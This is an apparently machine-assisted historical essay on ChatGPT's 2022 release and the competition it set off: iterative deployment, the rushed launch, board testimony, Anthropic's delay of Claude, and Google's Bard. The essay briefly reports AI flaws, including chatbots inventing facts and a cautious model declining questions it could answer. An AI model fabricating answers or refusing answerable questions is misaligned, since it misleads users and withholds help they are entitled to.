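# ChatGPT's release and the commercial AI race it set off

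## What ChatGPT was, and the case for releasing AI early

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released, free to use, on 30 November 2022. Users typed questions or requests in ordinary language, and the program replied, keeping track of the conversation so that each message could build on the last. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a research preview and asked users for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's president said it reached a million users within five days, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). Within a few months, Google and Microsoft had rushed out their own chatbots, and investors were looking for rivals to fund. OpenAI maintains that releasing AI early and in stages gives people time to adjust to it. People still disagree about whether ChatGPT's release gave them that time or shortened it by starting a race.

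ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a great deal of text and can then answer questions and write. The first version used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. Little about the model was new to specialists by November. Developers had been using much the same models for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive the reply.

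OpenAI added a chat window and tuned the underlying model. A raw language model continues whatever text it gets, which may not produce an answer. To fix this, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked several of its replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores replies by how highly people are likely to rate them. Over several rounds, the company adjusted the chatbot towards replies with high scores.

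At launch, OpenAI published a list of ChatGPT's flaws. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and the company expected this to be hard to fix because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and because a more cautious model declined questions it could answer correctly. Rewording a question could turn "I don't know" into a right answer. Replies ran long, partly because the trainers preferred long ones. Some harmful requests got through the filters.

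### Other chatbots in late 2022

Several companies had comparable systems. Google had built two chatbots, Meena and then LaMDA, but had not opened either to the general public. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who worked on ChatGPT, later said in an interview that they were specialised for playing a persona and used more for fun than for tasks such as reworking code, according to TwinMind's machine-written summary, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, also had a chatbot. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research because it was wary of demonstrating frontier capabilities. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed.

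Other chatbots did reach the public, but with less effect. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for American users in August 2022, and few people took much notice. That November it released a demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it three days later, after scientists showed how fluently it made things up. Character.AI, a start-up whose founders had worked on LaMDA, opened a test version in September for chatting with invented characters. Years earlier, Microsoft had removed its Twitter bot Tay after internet trolls fed it offensive phrases and it began tweeting similar ones. OpenAI researchers cited the episode in 2019 as the standard example of unsophisticated misuse.

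In September 2022, DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under Google's parent company, described a chat model and warned that its rules "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". That December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly called ChatGPT "not yet ready to be relied on for anything important". The overview *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* quotes both remarks. The two laboratories seem to have agreed that their chatbots were unreliable, but they differed over what to do about it. Brockman favoured "shipping early & often", hoping that real use would show how to make the system dependable.

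### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. It means releasing increasingly capable systems to the public and learning from their use, instead of building in private and releasing once. OpenAI made the case for it at length in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay that defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

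OpenAI writes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, and that good decisions about what AI may do, or how to handle lost jobs, depend on how AI develops, which nobody can foresee. Planning "in a vacuum" is therefore very difficult, it argues, and a developer needs experience of running real systems among real users. The developer gets that experience by releasing a system, watching what happens, correcting it and releasing the next. OpenAI argues for doing this while the stakes are relatively low, because a mistake with a weak system does less harm than the same mistake with a strong one.

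The same releases also let people find out at first hand what the systems do well and badly, and give policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation. If each release is a small enough step, none has to go right first time. OpenAI wants to minimise what it calls "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

The case for releasing AI early depends heavily on the assumptions that weak systems resemble strong ones closely enough for the lessons to transfer, and that the gaps between releases are long enough for slow institutions to adapt.

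OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". It also expected that even a transition that began slowly would go quickly in its final stages, and thought AI developers might then have to coordinate to slow down so that society could adapt. Critics objected that this defers caution to some indefinite later point, as in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. In its own essay, OpenAI described the race as a future possibility, although Google and Microsoft had both announced their answers to ChatGPT earlier the same month.

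The essay is weak evidence of why OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it came out almost three months later. In the launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT the latest step in its iterative deployment, but the reasons it gave were getting feedback and finding unknown flaws, and it did not mention giving society time to adapt.

### Where the policy came from

By then, OpenAI had experience to support the learning half of the argument. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, it reviewed nearly two years of giving developers access to GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5. The company had worried most about political disinformation, and had capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI had also caught hundreds of actors misusing the model,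 often in ways that its early risk assessments had not stressed, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A laboratory probably could not have learned this without outside users.

But the procedure in that post was more careful than the one OpenAI followed for ChatGPT. OpenAI described starting with small groups in private tests, reviewing individual uses and applying the lessons before any larger launch. ChatGPT was open to the public from its first day. In OpenAI's defence, developers had already been using the underlying models for months.

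The part of the argument about giving society time to adjust goes back to GPT-2. OpenAI announced that model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It published a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that the nine-month staged release let OpenAI study the risks of each size before releasing the next. They also hoped it had given the public time to become a little more skeptical of what it reads.

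Researchers made some useful findings in the interval. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cites an experiment by research partners at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Software for detecting machine-written text reached accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but a practical detector would probably need at least 99.9%. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums and almost no sign of anyone carrying it out. They cautioned that misuse by governments and skilled criminals would be harder to see.

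GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for ChatGPT. OpenAI had the full model before the first stage of the release, so it could decide how long to wait before publishing it. More than five other groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but by August 2019 none had published a full-size model, and some had adopted staged releases themselves. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as time for reducing risk, and says that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. It also records how easily a developer can lose control of the schedule: the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had begun to release in stages, leaked after 12 days. Under iterative deployment, the next stage is a new and stronger model that competitors may also be trying to build, so no single company sets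 the length of the wait.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI later gave a different account of this episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a March 2025 post that contrasts two pictures of progress. In the first, AGI arrives in one sudden jump, and developers can only practise for it by treating today's weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. (The blogger Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier wording, which described the caution as "disproportionate to their apparent power".) In the second, AGI is one point along a series of improving systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that this second view suits the company's commercial strategy.

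Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, publicly objected to part of the post. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage praised most of it but called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Brundage said none of this rested on the idea that AGI would arrive in a jump. The larger complaint was about the burden of proof, since Brundage read the post as treating worries as alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping". Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

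The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. The reasons in them are disinformation, impersonation and spam, not a sudden arrival of AGI. But in February OpenAI announced only that it was withholding the trained model and would discuss its strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" appeared in May, when, as MIT Technology Review put it, OpenAI revised its stance, so OpenAI probably worked out the incremental plan along the way.

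Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since come to agree partly with Brundage's account. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called iterative deployment controversial at the time and "one of our best decisions ever". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes the fear over GPT-2 as "a misplaced worry" that nonetheless led the company to discover iterative deployment. Brundage would presumably still dispute "misplaced", since the absence of harm after a cautious release does not show that the caution was a mistake. Altman said the policy was needed because society has to contend with each successive level of AI capability, and "that requires time".

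### Time gained and time lost

OpenAI's 2025 post called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test". According to the post, people who expected a sudden jump saw the release as harmful to safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn. This account leaves out people who expect steady progress but fear that the release sped it up.

One argument for releasing AI early is that it can lengthen the time the public and governments have to adjust, between seeing what AI can do and the arrival of AI that demands a response from them. It does this by reducing an overhang, meaning progress that is already possible but not yet used or noticed, so that it arrives abruptly later. GPT-3.5 was a small overhang, since developers had the models for months before most people learned, more or less at once, what they could do. If every company had kept its chatbot private for another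 five years, the surprise would presumably have been much bigger. But release does not reliably clear an overhang. Three years after ChatGPT, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) still described the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it as "immense".

OpenAI has also described a drawback of releasing AI early. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model that followed GPT-3.5, defines acceleration risk as the danger that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and AI reaching a given level sooner. The company gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It also recruited expert forecasters, who predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI added that, judging by its recent launches, quiet publicity has limited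 effect when a release makes a new ability accessible. It did not name a product, but ChatGPT fits that description.

Suppose a release warns the public *w* months earlier and, through the competition it sets off, brings forward the AI that demands a response by *a* months. The time available to adjust then changes by *w* − *a* months, so whether ChatGPT's release gained or lost time depends on which effect was larger. To take invented figures, if ChatGPT alerted governments a year early and brought powerful AI three months closer, they gained nine months. If it brought powerful AI eighteen months closer, they lost six.

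## Why OpenAI launched in November 2022

OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 instead, largely because its executives feared that a competitor would release one first.

### The order to ship

The most specific account of the launch's timing comes from a June 2026 Reuters report, which relied on four unnamed people and ran in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). During 2022, some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", and Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Officials considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

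The rumours were sensitive at OpenAI because they involved Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found a company that promised to put safety first. Many OpenAI employees saw their departure as a rebuke to Altman.

Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* had described much the same sequence in a February 2023 column, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Three people told Roose that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November, an executive told surprised employees to release a free chatbot within two weeks, and they did so in thirteen days. According to Roose's sources, some executives worried that other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4, and thought that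 feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one.

Employees who spoke on the record put less weight on competition. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI researchers Liam Fedus and Christina Kim recalled a debate about whether to wait for GPT-4, in which some colleagues wanted a more polished product after seeing other companies' chatbots fail. They said that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman favoured an early release because they thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Four of ChatGPT's builders, including Schulman and Fedus, did not mention competitors when they explained the release in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023).

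Reuters, Roose and The Verge agree that OpenAI could have waited for GPT-4 and that it settled on a November launch only about two weeks beforehand. They differ over who decided, though Altman may have given the order and Schulman set the date. Roose reported two compatible motives, a wish for feedback and fear of a competitor. Fear of a competitor explains the deadline better. With GPT-4 due in a few months, OpenAI needed feedback fairly soon, but it did not need to launch within two weeks to get it.

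That conclusion rests on anonymous sources, and Reuters's four may include some of Roose's three, so the two reports may not be fully independent. But the researchers who emphasised feedback were speaking publicly about their employer's product and had an obvious reason not to mention competition.

OpenAI rushed the final checks on ChatGPT, but building it took more than two weeks. The Verge traces the project to WebGPT, a December 2021 tool that searched the internet and wrote answers, and whose conversational interface the team adapted for GPT-3.5. Kim said that much of the system existed by mid-November, but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities.

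### What OpenAI expected and tested

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. A chatbot the company had shown at a Microsoft conference earlier in the year had drawn almost no interest. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when somebody suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, in an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison, described a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. On the eve of the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a *New York Times* report quoted by New Savanna (2023).

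These guesses matter for the argument that early release gives society time to adjust. A chatbot with 50,000 users could teach its developer a good deal but would warn few people, so OpenAI probably did not launch ChatGPT mainly to alert the public, even if the launch had that effect. OpenAI also worried about being upstaged, which is consistent with expecting little attention. It already had the model and most of the software, so launching first took little effort, and it could doubt that chatbots would catch on while still not wanting Anthropic to find out first.

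Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that people inside the company saw the "research preview" as an early look at a more polished version. The team held ChatGPT to the same safety standard as its previous models, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and Agarwal and others considered it safe enough. Testers got ChatGPT to produce unwanted material, but GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds. Agarwal said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

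Before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI tried earlier versions on outside users for a few months and gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives of the team, roughly a tenth of whom used it every day. Once the launch date was set, the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and concentrated on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI do what its users want, said that "everybody at OpenAI" sat down and tried to break the model, and that outside groups did the same. Schulman worried most that the model made things up. The team checked before the launch that ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual and safe than other models, "according to our limited evaluations".

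Hao and Warzel reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice that ChatGPT had launched. Leike's "everybody" was therefore probably an overstatement, although some people may have tested the model without knowing when it would come out.

Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 was a sensible way to check whether the new chatbot could do a new kind of harm, but it could not show what would happen when millions of people used ChatGPT. Agarwal later said that problems the company already knew about became urgent because ChatGPT was so popular. Red-teaming also could not predict how Google, Microsoft or investors would respond, and OpenAI had little reason to study that question because it expected 50,000 users.

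### What the board knew

Three former members of the nonprofit board that oversaw OpenAI have testified that management did not properly inform the board about the launch. They testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he cofounded, of abandoning its charitable purpose. Helen Toner said the board learned of the launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Tasha McCauley gave similar testimony, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists Sam Altman's failure to tell the board about the launch among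 the complaints that she and other directors had.

The third director, Shivon Zilis, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) places this objection while OpenAI was preparing the release. That timing would be hard to reconcile with Toner's account, since directors could not have objected to a launch they had not heard of. But Zilis's words could equally describe a complaint made after the release, which would be consistent with Toner's account.

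None of the three is a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Two directors who joined OpenAI's board after the dismissal have rejected Toner and McCauley's account, citing a law firm's review of more than 30,000 documents. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But those claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle what the directors knew about ChatGPT.

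Management's silence is easier to understand if it thought it was putting a new interface on an old model. But the directors outside management would have had no chance to ask why the launch could not wait or how competitors might respond.

### 30 million users or 100 million

ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days, twenty times the upper end of what most employees had guessed. When Brockman tweeted in December that it had reached two million, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, saying it was unwise to advertise such fast growth. Two people familiar with Altman's views told Roose that Altman worried about a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations for future releases.

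Sources give two very different figures for how many users ChatGPT had after two months. Two people with knowledge of OpenAI's numbers told Roose that it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. The better-known figure is 100 million users in January 2023, which MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* attributed to "some estimates". In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison explains that the larger figure came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from data collected by browser extensions. He considers the insiders' figure much more reliable.

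The number of visits also supports the lower figure. Five million visits a day make about 155 million in a month, which is about one and a half visits each for 100 million people, or about five each for 30 million. The larger figure is possible if many people tried ChatGPT once and never came back, but that would be surprising for a product that people were supposedly adopting in their daily lives. On either figure, ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

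### Claude's delay as a costly signal

Anthropic chose not to release Claude in 2022 and launched it a few months after ChatGPT. The delay probably hurt the company commercially. According to Reuters, Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, discusses this choice. It was published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner worked while also sitting on OpenAI's board. The report examines how governments can tell what AI developers and other states really intend. Any company can announce that it cares about safety, so the announcement alone proves little. The report recommends looking for costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down or breaks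 its word.

They distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in public, such as a promise to have models tested, so that breaking it is embarrassing.
- **Sunk costs** are priced in from the start, as when a developer invests heavily in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall in the future, as with a commitment to keep verifying what an AI system does.
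- **Reducible costs** also come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one example.

Imbrie and colleagues classed the delay of Claude's release as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up potential future revenue by holding the chatbot back until another company had released something similar. A company that only pretended to care about safety would have had a strong reason to launch. They wrote that the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused.

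The example does not quite fit the general definition, because Anthropic gave up revenue by sticking to its decision, whereas the definition concerns what would be lost by reversing one. The sacrifice also did not bind the company later, and critics have since accused it of dropping its restraint when it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic described as a frontier model. Still, giving up revenue is better evidence of the company's priorities in 2022 than a statement of values would have been.

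The same analysis covers the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Researchers interested in the model's risks received the card well, but Imbrie and colleagues thought it had done less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had not published such detailed testing for ChatGPT, presumably because GPT-3.5 was already in wide use. ChatGPT's success alarmed other technology companies, and some tried to speed up or get around their safety and ethics reviews, as Google did with its "green lane" for fast approval. Imbrie and colleagues found this "strikingly similar to the race-to-the-bottom dynamics" that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They added that OpenAI had also been criticized over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, and how easily users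 got around its safeguards.

The reaction of OpenAI's competitors is rather weak evidence of what OpenAI intended, since almost nobody at the company foresaw that reaction. The order to ship in two weeks is stronger evidence, because it shows that OpenAI was willing to rush a release for fear of a competitor, whatever it expected to happen next.

### Altman's objection

Altman reprimanded Toner for the report. In an email to colleagues, which the *New York Times* saw and Futurism quotes, he argued that it put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, adding that he did not feel he and Toner agreed about the damage. Toner defended the report as an academic analysis but told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better.

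Altman's concern about the investigation was reasonable, because a regulator could quote a director's criticism against the company. But Toner's duty as a director was to a nonprofit whose stated mission was to benefit humanity, and that duty may sometimes require saying that a competitor behaved better. The report's factual claims about ChatGPT were also fairly mild, and Google's reaction, for instance, was already public.

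Senior figures at OpenAI then discussed whether Toner should leave the board. The writer Gwern, quoted by Willison, argued that Altman was using "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext, since removing Toner would have given him a temporary majority to appoint friendly directors. Gwern inferred this motive from the number of votes on each side, and the email does not confirm it. In November 2023, Toner, McCauley and two other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner then lost her seat. Futurism treats the quarrel over the paper as one of the final causes of the dismissal. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified in 2026 that the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour rather than any single action.

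### Whether holding back prevented a race

*Decoding Intentions* contrasts Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot with OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. If Reuters's sources are right, the two decisions were connected, because rumours about Anthropic's chatbot made Altman hurry.

Reuters did not report that Anthropic had any launch planned that November. But to a competitor, a company withholding a working chatbot looks much like one about to release it. Anthropic publicly explained its restraint only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A public promise in 2022 not to go first might have reassured OpenAI, and would have been a clear case of tying hands. It would also have revealed that Claude existed, which could have caused the excitement Anthropic was trying to avoid.

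Even so, the rumour had far less effect than a release would have. It brought one company's launch forward by a few months, whereas ChatGPT changed the plans of much of the industry. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the wider race might have started then, though it might not have, given how little notice people took of BlenderBot 3 in August. Anthropic's delay therefore probably put off the public race for a while, or at least did nothing to hasten it, but it could not prevent one. To do that, Anthropic would have needed either to keep Claude secret or to convince OpenAI that it was in no hurry to launch. If Anthropic had never trained Claude, OpenAI would not have faced this source of pressure, but another company could still have launched first.

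OpenAI was also considering releasing a chat assistant in March 2023 regardless of what Anthropic did, so the rumour probably affected when it launched one more than whether it did. Under the March plan, the public would have got the chat assistant and GPT-4 together. Because OpenAI hurried, people had a few months with the weaker model first, as iterative deployment recommends.

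## Google's emergency response and the launch of Bard

ChatGPT looked like a new way to find information, and Google earned most of its money from search. Google had the technology to respond. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017. It also had an unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, whose dialogue skills Kahn (2023) called superlative in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Google had opened a chatbot called Bard to the public and loosened the checks that such products had to pass.

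### Why Google had held its chatbots back

The best evidence of Google's reasons for holding back dates from before ChatGPT's launch, when the company did not yet have to explain a late start. About four weeks before ChatGPT launched, Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior Google researcher, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls". Fortune (2023) reported that he did not think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way at that stage.

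LaMDA's answers could be inaccurate, biased or bizarre. Jack Krawczyk, who later ran product development for Bard, told Kahn that he had spent most of 2022 talking about adding LaMDA to Google Assistant, the company's voice helper. Hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact, stood in the way, and Krawczyk's colleagues were waiting for a sign that users would tolerate it.

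Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff at a meeting in December 2022 that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, so the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

Google's procedures also took time. LaMDA had gone through eleven ethics reviews by late 2022, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), but outsiders could still try it only in a few experimental applications. Former employees complained to Kahn about "mind-boggling" red tape around even small improvements to existing products.

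Google also had a financial reason to worry. Search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, and most of it came from advertisements beside lists of links. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on anything. In the New York Times that December, Grant and Metz quoted Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, as saying the company had "a business model issue".

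The US Justice Department made this last motive part of its antitrust case over search. It argued that Google had held back generative AI, which produces text or images, for fear of losing its monopoly, and cited Google's speed once Microsoft entered the race as proof. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity" (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Both sides were trying to win a case, and the department needed to show that consumers had suffered, for example through delayed innovation. But Google's speed shows only that it had a working model, and Bard's early answers suggest that the worry about accuracy was justified.

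Concern for the public does not fully explain why Google held back. In 2020, the company blocked its leading AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive and discriminatory language. That fits a company protecting its reputation better than one worried only about harm to users. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that the company had underinvested in the technology and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", as quoted in *Sergey Brin* (2025).

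### The code red and the green lane

In December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, wrote that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned staff from research and other departments, including some in Trust and Safety who normally dealt with harmful content, to develop and release AI products before a conference in May.

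It is unclear who declared the emergency. The New York Times named Pichai in January, but he denied it in a podcast interview in March. The newspaper's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* then attributed the order to "someone in management". Pichai did acknowledge "asking teams to move with urgency", so the dispute is mostly about the label. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in the five weeks after ChatGPT's release. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily duties in 2019, came back to help.

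According to Wired's 2025 reconstruction, Google gave a team led by Sissie Hsiao a hundred days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public after 111 days, so the team roughly kept to the schedule.

That left little time to collect the human ratings that RLHF depends on. OpenAI already had conversations with millions of users to learn from, while Google relied on contractors. Some of them, who worked for the outsourcing firm Appen, later complained to the US National Labor Relations Board that they had lost their jobs for speaking out about low pay and unreasonable deadlines. One said that raters had as little as five minutes to judge a detailed answer on a subject such as the origins of the Civil War. The workers feared that hurried ratings would make Bard unsafe. Google told Kahn that the dispute was between Appen and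 its employees, and that the ratings were only one of many sources of data used to train and test Bard.

By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Slashdot. The newspaper had seen a slide presentation that also set out how Google would approve products faster:

- A fast-track review called the "Green Lane" would push the employees who checked AI for fairness and ethics to approve projects more quickly.
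- Google would find ways for the teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews.
- The company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. Those are mostly legal risks to Google, whereas its executives had publicly attributed the delay to the danger of false and toxic answers. In a comparison included in the slides, Google's tools for spotting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content did worse than people, and worse than OpenAI's tools according to OpenAI's published figures. Google therefore knew that its filters were probably behind when it decided to speed up its reviews.

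Altman tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. He was probably right about what the word meant, but Google was responding to a product that, according to Reuters's sources, Altman had ordered to be released quickly because he feared Anthropic.

### The telescope error

Pichai (2023) announced Bard on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey*, writing that it would go first to "trusted testers" and to the wider public in the coming weeks. Google used a small version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so it could serve more people and gather more feedback. As an example, Pichai suggested asking Bard to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old.

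Google's advertisement showed Bard answering that question. One of its answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to the Reuters report, which RTÉ published as *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*.

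One wrong sentence about astronomy probably did not cause the whole loss, although Kahn called it "a $100 billion mistake". Reuters also blamed the Paris event, which failed to impress and gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. A day earlier, Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot in its Bing search engine and said a version was already available. Investors were presumably reacting to the chance that Google would lose ground in search, which the error made easier to believe.

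The error suggests that the announcement was rushed. Google had picked the question and published Bard's answer in its own advertisement, apparently without anyone checking it. The advertisement also appeared before the trusted tester programme was properly under way. A spokesperson said that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with the trusted testers.

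Employees questioned Pichai and Krawczyk about the company's plans at a staff meeting on 2 March, after what Mollman (2023) described as a "demoralizing" demonstration. By then, Google was presenting Bard as something other than search, and Krawczyk later called it "a creative collaborator". In February, Pichai had promised that Bard would draw on the web for "fresh, high-quality responses". Under the new description, people had less reason to expect accuracy, but they could still ask Bard for facts.

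### ChatGPT's part and Microsoft's part

Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event and may well have wanted to get in first, but it had made the main decisions earlier. It had reassigned staff in December and planned its new products and faster reviews by January. Pichai had also mentioned the chatbot on an earnings call before announcing it, according to *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023).

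Google's emergency began with ChatGPT. Grant and Metz reported the code red in December 2022, before Microsoft and OpenAI announced their extended partnership in January 2023. The Justice Department argued instead that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans to put ChatGPT into Bing became public, and then declared a code red. Google could have guessed that a deal was coming, since Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019.

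Microsoft's event gave Google a reason to announce Bard on 6 February, six weeks before the public could use it, and gave investors something to compare with Google's Paris presentation. It probably also added to the pressure to open Bard in March.

Pichai has since suggested that ChatGPT made only a small difference to the timing. At a Salesforce conference in 2025, he credited OpenAI with going first and said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", as NDTV reported. He added that the chatbot had not yet reached a level at which people would have accepted it from Google. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Bard forward by a few months at most, and its main effect was to make Google launch before it was satisfied with the quality. But his estimate flatters his own company. Before ChatGPT, Ghahramani had described a wide release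 as irresponsible "at this stage", and Krawczyk's colleagues were still waiting for a sign that users were ready. Without ChatGPT, Google might therefore have waited much longer.

### How Google reviewed Bard

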